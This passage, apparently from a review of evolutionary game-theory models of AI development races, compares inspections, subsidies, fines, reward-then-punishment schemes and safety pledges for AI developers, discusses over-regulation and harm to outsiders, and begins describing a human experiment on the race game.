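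Even with private inspection, the government still has to monitor developers, as Bova and colleagues stress. It can take back an inspector's payment only if it finds out that the inspector missed a violation. In the model, it always does. If it finds out only with probability *m*, a low-quality inspector with responsive clients keeps its payment the rest of the time, and high quality is more profitable only if *mg* is greater than 1. A payment of 1.2 then works only if the government discovers at least 83 per cent of missed violations. If such violations came to light only through disasters, and the disaster risk was 0.6, the payment would have to be at least 1.67.

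Developers might also reward inspectors for overlooking unsafe development, a problem that Bova and colleagues discuss but don't model. Under the model's payoffs, an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 16 more per round with a low-quality inspector than with a high-quality one, whereas vigilant pay makes high quality worth only 0.2 more to the inspector. The two amounts may not be on the same scale, but a developer close to a very large prize could probably outbid the government. Bova and colleagues think that having many competing inspectors would make collusion harder. That seems doubtful if developers choose their own inspector, because each would need to corrupt only one.

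### Later models of regulatory incentives

Recent models tend to study regulation outside a race. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users repeatedly decide whether to trust AI developers, and developers pay a fixed penalty for releasing unsafe systems. Strong enforcement favours safe development in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies survive or dominate. The penalty is part of the rules, so the model has no inspector who could neglect inspections.

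*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) combines regulatory reward and punishment in a system of three interacting parties. All three cooperated when both incentives were strong, but when both were weak, the system reached the same non-cooperative outcome from any starting mix of behaviour. The condition for full cooperation includes the term F(1 + α), where *F* is the reward and α the intensity of punishment, so a larger reward can make up for weaker punishment. Reward and punishment are less interchangeable in the AI race, where a sanction can change who wins the prize.

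*Media and responsible AI governance* adds commentators who can investigate either developers or the regulators who are supposed to check them. Investigating regulators could reveal violations they missed, and a vigilant incentive depends on that information.

Neither these models nor those of Bova and his co-authors use data on real sanctions. Han and colleagues note in a 2026 review that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulation.

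## What sanctions and rewards cost for the safety they buy

Cost-efficiency has two meanings in this literature. For a developer that punishes or rewards another, it is the ratio of the change in the other developer's speed to the speed the first developer loses. Han and colleagues, for example, call punishment efficient when it slows the punisher much less than its target. For an institution, it is the total the institution must spend to reach a given level of safety.

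An incentive with a good ratio of effect to cost can still have a large total cost, because the total also depends on how often the incentive is used. Peer punishers who give up 1 unit of speed for an effect of 1 have a poor ratio, but they lose no speed once the unsafe developers are gone. Peer rewarders who give up 1.5 units for an effect of 3 have a better ratio, but they lose that speed whenever they race a safe developer. Two rewarders help each other, whereas a government gets no such help in return, so the number of developers it has to pay matters much more.

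### A subsidy and a fine in the race

Suppose a government adds a fixed percentage to safe developers' winnings. With *s* = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, an always-unsafe (AU) developer's prize income against an even mix of rivals is (1 − 0.6) × 3 × 1.5 = 1.8 times that of an always-safe (AS) developer. The subsidy must therefore exceed 80 per cent for imitation to favour safe work. The equivalent fine on unsafe developers' race earnings is 44 per cent, if detection is certain.

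Once everyone works safely, nobody owes a fine, but the government owes every developer a reward. Each developer earns 50 per round from the prize and another 40 from the government. Over a 100-round race between two developers, the government pays 8,000 in rewards, in addition to the prize of 10,000, and it has to pay those rewards again in every later race.

The table shows how the two amounts change as safe work spreads. Both are averages per developer per round over the whole population.

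| Share of safe developers | Government pays in subsidies | Government collects in fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 32 | 3 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

Like the fine, the subsidy does little to move an unsafe industry toward safety, because it only adds to a safe developer's winnings, and a safe developer that loses to unsafe rivals has none. At these minimum rates, safe work becomes more profitable than unsafe work only when about half of the developers are safe.

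The government could cut the subsidy later. A single AU developer among AS developers earns 61 per round while they earn 51, so a subsidy of about 20 per cent would remove its advantage, but this would still cost 10 per developer per round indefinitely. Above a risk of about 0.67, a lone AU developer earns less than the others even without the subsidy, so the government could stop paying until unsafe work returned.

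A government could instead pay only those safe developers who lose to an unsafe rival. A payment of 40 per round meets the same risk-dominance condition as the 80 per cent subsidy, and the government would owe nothing if every developer were safe. However, a lone AU developer in a fully safe industry would earn 61 against the others' 51, so the population would tend towards an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, and the government would have to keep paying.

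Fining developers also costs money, because the regulator has to keep inspecting even when it finds nothing. If inspections stopped, the first developer to cut corners would again earn 61. Suppose inspection costs 1 per developer per round, which is what a high-quality inspector pays in Bova and colleagues' model (though the two scales may not match). A fully safe industry would then cost the government 1 per developer with a fine and 41 with a subsidy, since the government also has to check that the developers it subsidises are safe.

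The 40 is a transfer, however, so developers gain what the government pays them. Society loses only what the government wastes in raising and distributing the money. At a risk of 0.6, changing from unsafe to safe work raises developers' average earnings by about 20 per round, so the subsidy leaves developers and the government better off overall if waste is less than 50 per cent of the amount paid. At a risk of 0.45, the subsidy rises to 74 per round and the gain falls to about 9, so waste of 12 per cent is enough to cancel the gain.

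A model can compare the costs of sanctions and rewards only if the regulator pays for each one it issues. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance*, the regulator pays the same fixed cost whether it rewards every company or none, so the model can't show which incentive is cheaper.

### When punishment is cheaper than reward

Han and colleagues don't calculate an institution's costs in the AI race, but exact results exist for ordinary cooperation games. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) mainly uses the Donation Game, in which each of two players can give up a small amount to provide the other with a larger benefit. Players who help are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors.

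In a population of *Z* players, a defector always earns more than a cooperator by the same amount,

D = cost of helping + benefit/(Z − 1).

With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and 100 players, *D* is 1.02. The institution either raises every cooperator's payoff by *v* or lowers every defector's payoff by *v*, and spends *v* on each of them. The expected total cost of rewarding is

E = (v/2) · Σ_{j=1}^{Z−1} (n_{1,j} + n_{Z−1,j}) · j.

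Here n_{1,j} is the expected number of time steps the population spends with *j* cooperators if it starts with a single cooperator, and n_{Z−1,j} is the expected number if it starts with a single defector. The formula averages the two cases. For punishment, *Z* − *j* replaces the final *j* because the institution pays for each defector.

Duong and Han prove that reward is cheaper if *v* is below *D* and punishment is cheaper if *v* is above it. The long-run share of cooperation in their model is

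1 / (1 + e^(−β(Z−1)(v−D))),

which is exactly one half when *v* equals *D*. An institution that wants cooperation more than half of the time therefore spends less if it punishes.

With 100 players and very strong selection, the formulas make reward only 19 per cent more expensive than punishment. The gap is this small because they count costs only while the population is mixed, with between one and *Z* − 1 cooperators. They leave out the rewards that a fully cooperative population would go on collecting, which are 40 per round in the race. If newcomers are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in uniform states, so a permanent institution would save far more than 19 per cent by punishing instead of rewarding.

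Duong, Durbac and Han (2022) acknowledge this limit for the same type of formula in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*. They say their results hold for a period long enough for one behaviour to take over but too short for the next newcomer to appear, which suits a temporary programme better than a standing regulator.

### Why a larger incentive can cost less

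Duong and Han show that the smallest incentive that reaches the target is the cheapest policy only when players follow payoffs loosely. In their example with three players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.8, the smallest reward that produces 70 per cent cooperation at β = 10 is 1.94, and the expected total cost is 26.4. Raising the reward to about 2.16 lowers the total to 25.6 and increases cooperation to above 99 per cent.

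When the reward barely exceeds *D*, cooperators and defectors earn nearly the same, so the population drifts back and forth for a long time while the institution keeps paying. A slightly larger reward ends the drift sooner. In this example, the effect appears when β is above 5.75, or above 3.04 with 50 players.

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki had already used optimal control theory in 2019 to calculate the best incentives for an infinitely large population in which nothing happens by chance. Duong and Han object that defectors disappear for good in such a model, whereas in a real population they can return, so the institution has to spend more. The deterministic approach also leaves out how closely players follow payoffs, which determines whether the smallest incentive is the cheapest.

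A sanction that is barely strong enough is also a poor choice in the race because, unlike in the Donation Game, the advantage of unsafe players depends on what the others do. At a risk of 0.6, developers who are always unsafe (AU) earn about 30 more than those who are always safe (AS) when safe work is rare, and about 10 more when nearly everyone is safe. A fine of just over 44 per cent leaves safe developers at a disadvantage until they make up half of the population. A larger fine lowers the share they need to reach.

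Duong and Han's formulas therefore don't apply directly to the race. They require the advantage to be constant, and Duong and colleagues explicitly leave games where it varies for later research.

### Counting the players' losses as well

Minimising the institution's spending leaves out how the incentives affect players' payoffs. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, include this effect by adding up all players' payoffs and subtracting the institution's spending. Each unit spent changes the target's payoff by *a* units, where *a* is the incentive's efficiency.

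A unit spent on reward gives the recipient *a*, so it directly changes welfare by *a* − 1. If *a* = 1, the reward is a pure transfer. A unit spent on punishment directly changes welfare by −(1 + *a*), because the institution loses the unit and the defector loses *a*. Punishment therefore raises welfare only if it increases cooperation enough to make up for both losses.

On this measure, reward usually wins. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if both incentives are equally efficient, reward gives higher welfare whenever

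a ≥ (Z − 2) / (Z + 2(Z − 1)H),

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*Z* − 1). With 100 players, the right side is about 0.09. Reward therefore gives higher welfare than an equally efficient punishment even if nine-tenths of the money never reaches the recipients.

Punishment can produce higher welfare than reward if it is much more efficient. In one example with 100 players, a reward delivers 0.3 units per unit spent. Punishment never produces higher welfare if it removes 0.45 units per unit spent, but it does at some incentive levels if it removes 0.6. To get this result, Nguyen and colleagues had to assume that helping creates 25 times as much benefit as it costs. With more ordinary benefits, the best level of punishment was often zero.

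The incentive that maximises welfare can also be very different from the cheapest one. If *a* is above 1, every unit of reward creates more than it costs, so large rewards raise welfare even after almost everyone cooperates. If *a* is below 1 and players respond weakly to payoffs, spending nothing can be best. Otherwise, the best incentive is usually close to the amount that just cancels the defector's advantage.

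This last result partly reflects how Nguyen and colleagues measure welfare. Like the cost formula, their total covers only the time when the population is mixed, so a slow transition adds more to it than a fast one. Under strong selection, the population stays mixed for nearly twice as long when the incentive exactly cancels the defector's advantage as when the incentive is larger. Some of the apparent gain from the smaller incentive therefore comes from adding up welfare over a longer period, which doesn't give a government a reason to prefer it.

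The case against punishment is weaker in the race, because a sanction can transfer the prize to another developer instead of destroying it. When the disaster risk is 0.6, an AU developer and its safe rival together earn about 62 per round. If an institution slows the AU developer by 1, the safe developer wins and their combined earnings rise to about 103, because a safe winner doesn't risk losing everything in a disaster. The government also receives the money from a fine, whereas nobody receives what defectors lose in Nguyen and colleagues' model.

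A delay that leaves the AU developer in first place is closer to punishment in cooperation games, because it lowers the winner's earnings per round and gives the safe rival little. The ranking of reward and punishment in those games should therefore apply better to weak slowdowns than to fines or to slowdowns that change the winner.

### Rewarding first and punishing later

Rewards and punishments are cheap when few people earn them. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs donations from only 5 per cent of the population can print the donors' names in a programme, which makes more sense than trying to punish the other 95 per cent.

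In their model, players form groups of five, and each can put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. A player therefore earns 0.6 more by keeping the unit than by contributing it, whatever the others do. An institution has a budget of δ per player, or 5δ per group, which it can split equally among the contributors as a reward or use to punish the non-contributors equally.

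In a group of five with a reward budget of δ per player, a lone contributor gets the whole 5δ, so a budget of just over 0.12 per player is enough to start contributions. If all five contribute, each gets only δ, and keeping them all contributing takes a budget of 0.6. Punishment needs the larger budget at the start. It takes 0.6 to change a group in which nobody contributes, while 0.12 can deter a lone non-contributor.

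Chen and colleagues let the institution reward contributors while they are rare and punish non-contributors once contributors are common. If both incentives are equally effective per unit spent, the best time to switch is when half of the population contributes, regardless of the budget or how much the pot is multiplied. If punishment is 1.5 times as effective as reward, the best time to switch under their formulas is when about 38 per cent contribute.

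When rewards and sanctions are equally effective, the switching policy can move a population from no contributions to full contribution on a budget of about 0.31 per player, roughly half of what either incentive needs alone. Chen and colleagues also find that it has the lowest cumulative cost, both for establishing cooperation and for restoring it after a single non-contributor appears. It takes about as long as the other policies. The results hold when players interact mainly with their neighbours.

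Duong and colleagues study a similar policy in populations where chance matters. In each period, the institution compares the cost of rewarding every cooperator with that of punishing every defector, and pays

v × min(j/a, (Z − j)/b),

where *a* and *b* now measure how efficient reward and punishment are. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) uses the same rule.

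Duong and colleagues prove that the mixed policy never costs more than reward or punishment alone, and that it costs less unless one incentive is at least *Z* − 1 times as efficient as the other. With equal efficiency and very strong selection, their formulas put the cost of the mixed policy at about 27 per cent of the cost of punishment alone for 100 players. For ten players, it is about 48 per cent, so an industry with only a few leading developers would save less.

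Letting players opt out, which helped punishers in Hauert and colleagues' model, can also save an institution money. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) combines this option with institutional incentives. In Chen and colleagues' game, a non-contributor's advantage is 0.6 in a group of five but only 0.33 in a group of three, so a smaller penalty can outweigh it when some players opt out. In the AI race, though, a developer that withdrew would still let a rival win the prize.

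### What switching would look like in the race

Rewarding first could help safe work get started in an unsafe industry, which a fine doesn't do. Suppose the risk is 0.6 and the government pays every safe developer 31 per round, whether or not it wins. The first safe developer then earns slightly more than the AU developers around it, so safe work can spread without relying on chance. Once half of the developers are safe, the government stops paying and introduces a fine of just over 44 per cent.

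Just before the switch, the payments reach about 15 per developer per round, averaged over the whole population. Afterward, the government pays only for inspection, whereas the permanent subsidy costs 40 per developer per round. The government could save more by reducing the payment as safe work spreads, since about 20 per safe developer is enough near the halfway point.

Duong and colleagues assume that the institution always knows how many players cooperate, but a regulator following this policy would have to inspect AI developers to find out how many work safely. If it overestimates that number and switches from rewards to fines when only 30 per cent are safe, the safe developers earn about 16 per round while the fined AU developers earn about 22, and safe work declines again. If it waits until 70 per cent are safe, the only harm is paying the reward for longer. A regulator that is unsure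 of the numbers should therefore switch late.

The institution also has to know the risk, because the first safe developer needs about 19 per round at a risk of 0.75 and about 42 at a risk of 0.45. In cooperation games, more cooperation is always better, so an institution can choose a target and look for the cheapest way to reach it. In the race's innovation zone, an institution that reached 90 per cent safe work, even in the cheapest way, would spend money and lower developers' average earnings.

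## When sanctions suppress development that is worth having

In these models, a sanction over-regulates if it reduces unsafe development at a level of risk where unsafe development gives developers a higher collective payoff than safe development. In a short race, this can happen only in the innovation zone, where the disaster risk is below 1 − 1/*s*.

### What over-regulation costs

With the standard numbers and a disaster risk of 0.1, each developer earns 77 × 0.9, or about 69 per round, if all are always unsafe (AU), and 51 if all are always safe (AS). Unsafe developers earn more because they finish races one and a half times as fast and lose their winnings in only one race out of ten. A sanction that makes the whole population safe therefore reduces developers' earnings by about a quarter.

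Peer punishment can prevent most unsafe work but lower average earnings. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and its target by 1, the payoff formulas with β = 0.01 give a long-run share of unsafe work of 12 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without punishment. Average earnings fall from 69 to 53.

The next table shows what developers gain or lose per round at other levels of risk if a sanction makes all of them safe.

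| Disaster risk | All unsafe earn | All safe earn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 51 | −26 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 51 | −18 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 51 | −11 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 51 | −3 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 51 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 51 | +13 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 51 | +20 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 51 | +28 |

A small mistake about the zone therefore costs little. Sanctions do serious damage only if the risk is far below the boundary.

Bova and colleagues use "over-regulation" more broadly, to include slowing down developers who keep working unsafely. Suppose neglecting safety doubles a developer's speed, and a regulator cuts the speedup to 1.5 times. At a risk of 0.1, imitation still leads developers to work unsafely, so the sanction makes nobody safer, but average earnings fall from 92 to 69. Han and his co-authors usually report the share of unsafe work, which would not show this loss.

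Both losses disappear if one counts total earnings from a single race instead of earnings per round.

### Why a regulator may not know the risk

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by imposing sanctions only in the dilemma zone, but it would have to know which zone a technology is in. Han and colleagues doubt that a regulator can know this early on, and cite a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The effects of a technology are hard to predict until many people use it, and by then it is hard to change.

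The regulator would need to know the speed advantage as well as the disaster risk. At a risk of 0.4, safe work is better for the group if neglecting safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, but unsafe work is better if neglecting safety makes them twice as fast. Companies that take every precaution don't find out how much faster they could have gone. The disaster risk is also hard to judge, because companies that take no precautions may not know whether they have avoided a disaster by luck.

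### Rewards when the risk is unknown

In 2021, Han and colleagues recommended rewards when the risk is unclear and sanctions when it is known to be high.

The following table tests this advice with two of the stronger incentives from earlier. The punishment slows the punisher by 0.3 and the target by 1. The reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3. The figures are long-run average earnings per round with β = 0.01.

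| Disaster risk | No incentive | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 53 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 51 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 51 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Suppose a regulator believes the risk is either 0.1 or 0.75. Rewarding safe developers does no harm at 0.1 and achieves most of what punishment would at 0.75. Punishment gives higher expected earnings only if the regulator thinks the chance of the higher risk is above about 70 per cent, so the advice works well here.

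If the risk is either 0.1 or 0.6, the reward achieves nothing at either level, and punishment is the better choice when the chance of the higher risk exceeds about 45 per cent.

A regulator might also know nothing about the risk and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With *s* = 1.5, a sanction could make everyone safe at every level of risk. Averaged over all possible risks, developers would then gain about 7 per round in the dilemma zone and lose about 4 in the innovation zone, for a net gain of about 3. They would gain less than 2 from the reward in the table, because it changes behaviour only near the top of the dilemma zone.

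With *s* = 3, the same sanction would gain them about 4 and cost them about 33. Keeping only the prize, the gain exceeds the loss when

2/(9s) > (s − 1)²/(2s),

which means when *s* is below 5/3. Under complete ignorance of the risk, the case for a sanction thus depends on how much time neglecting safety saves.

In the compliance zone, developers come to work safely by imitating more successful rivals, even without sanctions. Sanctions there would help only by making an unsafe industry change sooner.

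### Averaging over what the regulator doesn't know

Bova and colleagues compare the two kinds of error by treating both the disaster risk and the speed advantage, *s*, as unknown. They let the risk range evenly from 0 to 1 and *s* from 1 to 5, and calculate how much private inspection changes developers' average payoff over the whole range.

This choice of range strengthens the case for caution about sanctions, because it puts about 60 per cent of cases in the innovation zone, 27 per cent in the dilemma zone and 13 per cent in the compliance zone. The possible losses from changing to safe work are also much larger than the possible gains. In the dilemma zone, a developer gains at most about 33 per round from the change, because at higher risks imitation leads developers to safe work without intervention. In the innovation zone, a developer can lose up to 50(*s* − 1) per round, which is 200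 when *s* is 5.

Without regulation, average earnings over the range are about 81 per round, counting only the prize. A sanction that made every developer safe across the range would add about 4 in the dilemma zone and take away about 35 in the innovation zone. But if *s* ranged only from 1 to 1.5, the same sanction would add 9 and take away 1.5. The gains and losses balance if the range ends at about 2.3. Neither range is based on measurements, so the average mostly reflects assumptions about the speed advantage.

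The next table shows how the detection rate affects the balance, using Bova and colleagues' range and payoffs. Inspectors slow the developers they catch to half the speed of a safe developer. In the middle column, inspectors stop inspecting wherever they can't deter unsafe work, while in the last column they continue. The calculation assumes that developers always settle on the risk-dominant behaviour, so it leaves out the drift that makes real outcomes less clear-cut.

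| Detection rate | Change in average earnings if inspectors stop | Change if inspectors continue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +2 | −3 |
| 60% | +4 | −16 |
| 80% | About 0 | −27 |
| 90% | −20 | −31 |

Better detection helps at first because it deters unsafe work in more of the dilemma zone. Above a detection rate of about 65 per cent, it also deters unsafe work that would have benefited the group more than safe work.

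Average welfare jumps once the vigilant payment to inspectors exceeds the cost of high-quality inspection. It falls again if the payment rises much further, because inspectors then keep slowing developers whom they can't deter. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer a payment only a little above the cost, and accept that this leaves more unsafe development in the dilemma zone.

They also consider what to do if inspectors are too good at detecting violations. Inspecting less often would lower the detection rate, but they doubt that random checks are always appropriate for AI. They prefer to make penalties milder while still requiring companies to correct whatever the inspector finds.

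Bova and colleagues imagine a regulator in 2023 who thinks that large language models carry a disaster risk of about 50 per cent and that neglecting safety makes development about four times as fast. By the payoff formulas, unsafe developers would then earn 101 per round and safe ones 51, so inspection would mainly over-regulate. It sounds strange to argue for less regulation of a technology with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and the conclusion follows only because the disaster in this calculation harms nobody but the developer.

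Beliefs about how risk and speed are related also affect how many cases we expect to fall in the dilemma zone. We should expect many more if the technologies that gain most from neglecting safety are also the most dangerous. Bova and colleagues mention this view and the objection that safety work may be more effective when a capability is close.

### Punishing only broken pledges

Han and colleagues propose a way to avoid over-regulation without measuring the risk. Before a race, each developer can pledge to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both developers pledge. Only a developer that breaks it can be punished, so one that refuses to pledge may work unsafely without penalty.

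Their model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Works safely if its rival pledges too, otherwise unsafely; never punishes |
| Pledging punisher | Yes | Does the same, but slows a rival that breaks its pledge |
| AU-in | Yes | Breaks the pledge and works unsafely |
| AS-out | No | Works safely |
| AU-out | No | Works unsafely |

The risk-dominance test shows why this could work. Two pledging punishers earn 51 each, leaving aside any cost of making the pledge. If one meets an AU-out developer, there is no agreement, so both work unsafely and earn 77(1 − p_r). Two AU-out developers earn the same. The pledging punisher is therefore risk-dominant over AU-out when

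51 + 77(1 − p_r) > 77(1 − p_r) + 77(1 − p_r).

This reduces to 51 > 77(1 − p_r), which is exactly the condition under which safe work gives the group a higher payoff. An AU-out developer can't exploit a pledging rival, because that rival stops taking precautions as soon as it learns there is no agreement. The outcome of imitation therefore depends on how the payoff to two safe developers sharing a prize compares with the payoff to two unsafe developers sharing one.

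In Han and colleagues' results, developers who make no pledge and work unsafely (AU-out) dominate in the innovation zone. Pledging punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers who make no pledge but work safely (AS-out) dominate in the rest of it and in the compliance zone. The results are similar under weaker and stronger selection. When an institution, rather than rival developers, punishes those who break their pledges, pledges again reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone without suppressing it in the innovation zone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three arrangements. Unconditional sanctions reduce unsafe work in both zones, while sanctions for broken pledges reduce it almost only in the dilemma zone.

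The success of AS-out developers at high risk is hard to derive from the payoffs. A pledging punisher works unsafely against them, since they haven't pledged, and takes the whole prize. Unless pledging greatly reduces a developer's payoff, this should favour the punishers even at a risk of 0.9. The population would be safe either way, so the discrepancy mainly affects which safe strategy wins, rather than how much unsafe work remains.

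The same payoffs give pledges two further advantages. A lone AS developer among AU developers earns only 0.6 per round, but a lone pledger among AU-out developers earns as much as they do. Pledging can therefore start in an unsafe industry without a group of developers accepting losses together. The threshold also stays the same with more than two developers in a race, provided pledgers work unsafely whenever anyone refuses. Pledgers would then spread slowly at first, because they gain only when everyone in a race has pledged.

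A regulator also has less need to adjust the strength of the sanction when it applies only to developers who break a safety pledge. If a penalty large enough to make them lose the race applied to all unsafe developers, it would also eliminate unsafe work in the innovation zone. A penalty for breaking a pledge doesn't, because developers can avoid it by not pledging.

The proposal depends on pledgers being willing to work unsafely against rivals who refuse to pledge. If they worked safely, those rivals would take the prize as before, and the threshold would return to 0.78. (A footnote in the paper reports similar results when players work safely without an agreement, but the captions to those results describe a change in the cheats' behaviour instead.) A company might find it hard to say publicly that it will abandon its precautions if a competitor doesn't sign, and if it doesn't mean it,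 the competitor has little reason to sign.

Someone also has to detect broken pledges. Bova and colleagues suggest private inspectors could do this alongside their work for the government, which would make the pledges more credible. They think combining the two could reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone while keeping payments to inspectors low.

### Harm to people outside the race

The main objection to all these judgements about over-regulation is that they are based only on what developers earn. Developers who pledge safety when it raises their earnings as a group will not pledge it merely because an accident would hurt other people.

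One can add this harm to the condition for safe work to be better. Suppose that for every unit of winnings a developer loses in a disaster, people outside the race lose *x* units. Keeping only the prize, and counting everyone's losses per round, safe work is better when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) − x·p_r·sB/(2W).

This simplifies to

**p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + x).**

The upper edge of the dilemma zone doesn't move, because developers still imitate whoever earns more and their own earnings haven't changed. With *s* = 1.5, it remains at 0.78, while the lower edge falls as follows:

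| Outsiders' loss per unit the developer loses | Safe work is better above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

At a risk of 0.1, the sanction in the first example leaves each developer 18 worse off per round. Without it, each developer would lose an average of 7.7 per round to disasters. The sanction is therefore worthwhile if outsiders lose more than about 2.4 times as much as the developers do. Outsiders' losses would exceed that threshold if an accident disrupted a power grid or a hospital system, but they might not if a consumer product failed.

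Outsiders can also benefit when a developer succeeds. If users gain *y* units for each unit the developer wins, and also lose that benefit in a disaster, the threshold becomes

p_r > (1 − 1/s)(1 + y)/(1 + y + x).

For example, with *x* = 10 and *y* = 9, the innovation zone extends up to a risk of 0.17, compared with 0.03 when users gain nothing. The objection is therefore strongest for technologies whose potential harm to outsiders is much greater than their benefits.

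A sanction that made everyone safe throughout Bova and colleagues' range would reduce average earnings by about 31 if disasters did not harm outsiders. If outsiders lost only about half as much in a disaster as the developer did, the sanction would break even on average, ignoring benefits to users.

Bova and colleagues report a similar change when they add external harm to their model. In their example, the harm equals 20 per cent of what society gains from having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, and private inspection improves welfare in a much wider range of cases than it does without the harm. Developers behave exactly as before because they don't bear the harm. Once the harm is large enough, Bova and colleagues consider over-regulation a minor concern and think larger payments and higher detection rates are justified.

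In another version of the model, a disaster affects every AI company, for instance because a government responds by restricting the whole industry. This enlarges the dilemma zone but also makes unsafe work easier to deter.

Bova and colleagues conclude that safety pledges can't replace government targets when outsiders are at risk. In the example with a risk of 0.1, developers would choose not to pledge, no matter how much an accident could harm others. A regulator could set a target that accounts for this harm, but would again need to estimate how likely and how large it is.

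### Long races, where the problem can be reversed

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that developers care mainly about their income in each round. Han and colleagues' example has a million steps and a prize of 10,000, so finishing first adds only about 0.01 per round, which makes almost no difference.

Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p_r), so unsafe work earns the group more when the disaster risk p_r is below 0.5. The advantage comes from saving the cost of safety, not from speed, since two equally fast developers divide the market equally. If safety cost 0.2 per round instead of 1, unsafe work would earn more only when the risk was below 0.1.

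Even so, imitation can lead developers to work safely at risks where they would all earn more by working unsafely. One reason is that some developers begin safely and then copy their rival's previous move. Copying fails in a short race, because the copier loses the prize by half a step, but it protects the developer's income in a long race, where the prize hardly matters. If nobody detects unsafe work, copiers are risk-dominant over AU developers above a risk of 0.25. At a risk of 0.4, a population of copiers works safely and earns 1 per round, although it would earn 1.2 if everyone worked unsafely.

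This result depends heavily on who bears the disaster risk. Against an always-unsafe (AU) developer, a copier works unsafely in every round except the first but finishes slightly behind, so in the model it faces no disaster risk. If the copier bore the same risk as its rival, it would be risk-dominant only when that risk was above 0.5, and copying would no longer produce over-regulation. Han and colleagues find the same when a disaster ruins both developers.

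Detection is a sturdier reason. Suppose that unsafe developers lose their income in any round in which someone discovers their unsafe work, and that this happens half of the time. Two unsafe developers then earn 1.5(1 − p_r) each, so unsafe work still pays the group more below a risk of 0.33. But a safe developer now takes the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught. The risk-dominance test becomes

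1 + 1.8 > (1 − p_r)(1.2 + 1.5),

which is true at every level of risk. At a risk of 0.1, imitation therefore selects safe work and an income of 1, although unsafe developers would earn 1.35 even after losing income to detection.

In such cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking, for instance by monitoring developers less. Stricter monitoring can remove the conflict by making unsafe work worse for the group as well, but this lowers average earnings. An incentive that helps in a short race can therefore be harmful in a long one. Regulators need to know whether developers care more about the final prize or about current income, but they don't need to predict exactly when a race will end.

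The objection about outsiders applies here too. In a long race without detection, unsafe work is better when the risk of disaster is below 0.5. If a disaster harms other people as much as it harms the developer, that threshold falls to 0.25. Encouraging companies to save money on safety would then be justified in far fewer cases.

### When some developers have more influence

The basic model gives every developer the same abilities and the same number of rivals, so it can't show whether sanctions hurt small companies more than large ones. Han and colleagues mention the concern that heavy regulation could discourage start-ups and leave the market to a few large firms.

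In their simulations of uneven networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues also made the best-connected developers work safely regardless of their payoff. In short races, a few such developers reduced unsafe work much more at a risk of 0.5, where safe work gives the group a higher payoff, than at 0.1, where it doesn't. Regulating only the most influential developers could therefore improve safety with less over-regulation than sanctioning everyone.

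In long races, the same policy easily suppressed beneficial risk-taking. Making only the best-connected developer safe, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone else safe too, even where unsafe development would have brought greater benefits. Without this intervention, uneven networks encouraged risk-taking in long races, mostly but not always where it benefited the group.

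These effects depend on well-connected developers earning more because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, networks with uneven connections behaved much like a population in which every developer has the same number of rivals. Targeting well-connected developers is therefore promising only if their connections raise their earnings, which makes others more likely to copy them.

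## How people and language models play the race game

Two studies from 2026 had people and language models play a version of the race. Neither let anyone punish or reward a developer, so they test the evolutionary models' assumptions about behaviour, not the incentives. They also don't test imitation, because players couldn't copy more successful developers from other races.

### The experiment with people

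Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and 340 finished. Each person played the role of a company and raced one randomly chosen rival. Safe work moved a player forward 1 step per round, and unsafe work 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds.

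The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winner who had been unsafe in every round then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all its earnings, depending on the treatment. As in the evolutionary models, the risk was proportionally lower for winners who had been unsafe less often, and losers faced no risk.

This race has no finish line, unlike the races in the evolutionary models. Unsafe work puts a player ahead but doesn't bring the prize sooner, so a punishment that only delayed the winner would have little effect.

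Two players who are always safe each earn 59 points on average, and two who are always unsafe each earn 68(1 − p_r), where p_r is the maximum risk. Safe work therefore earns the pair more when p_r is above 0.13, and it is risk-dominant when p_r is above 0.66. The 10 per cent treatment is thus in the innovation zone, the 60 per cent treatment in the dilemma zone and the 90 per cent treatment in the compliance zone.

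### What the planned tests found

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to work more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they worked unsafely. The data supported neither prediction.

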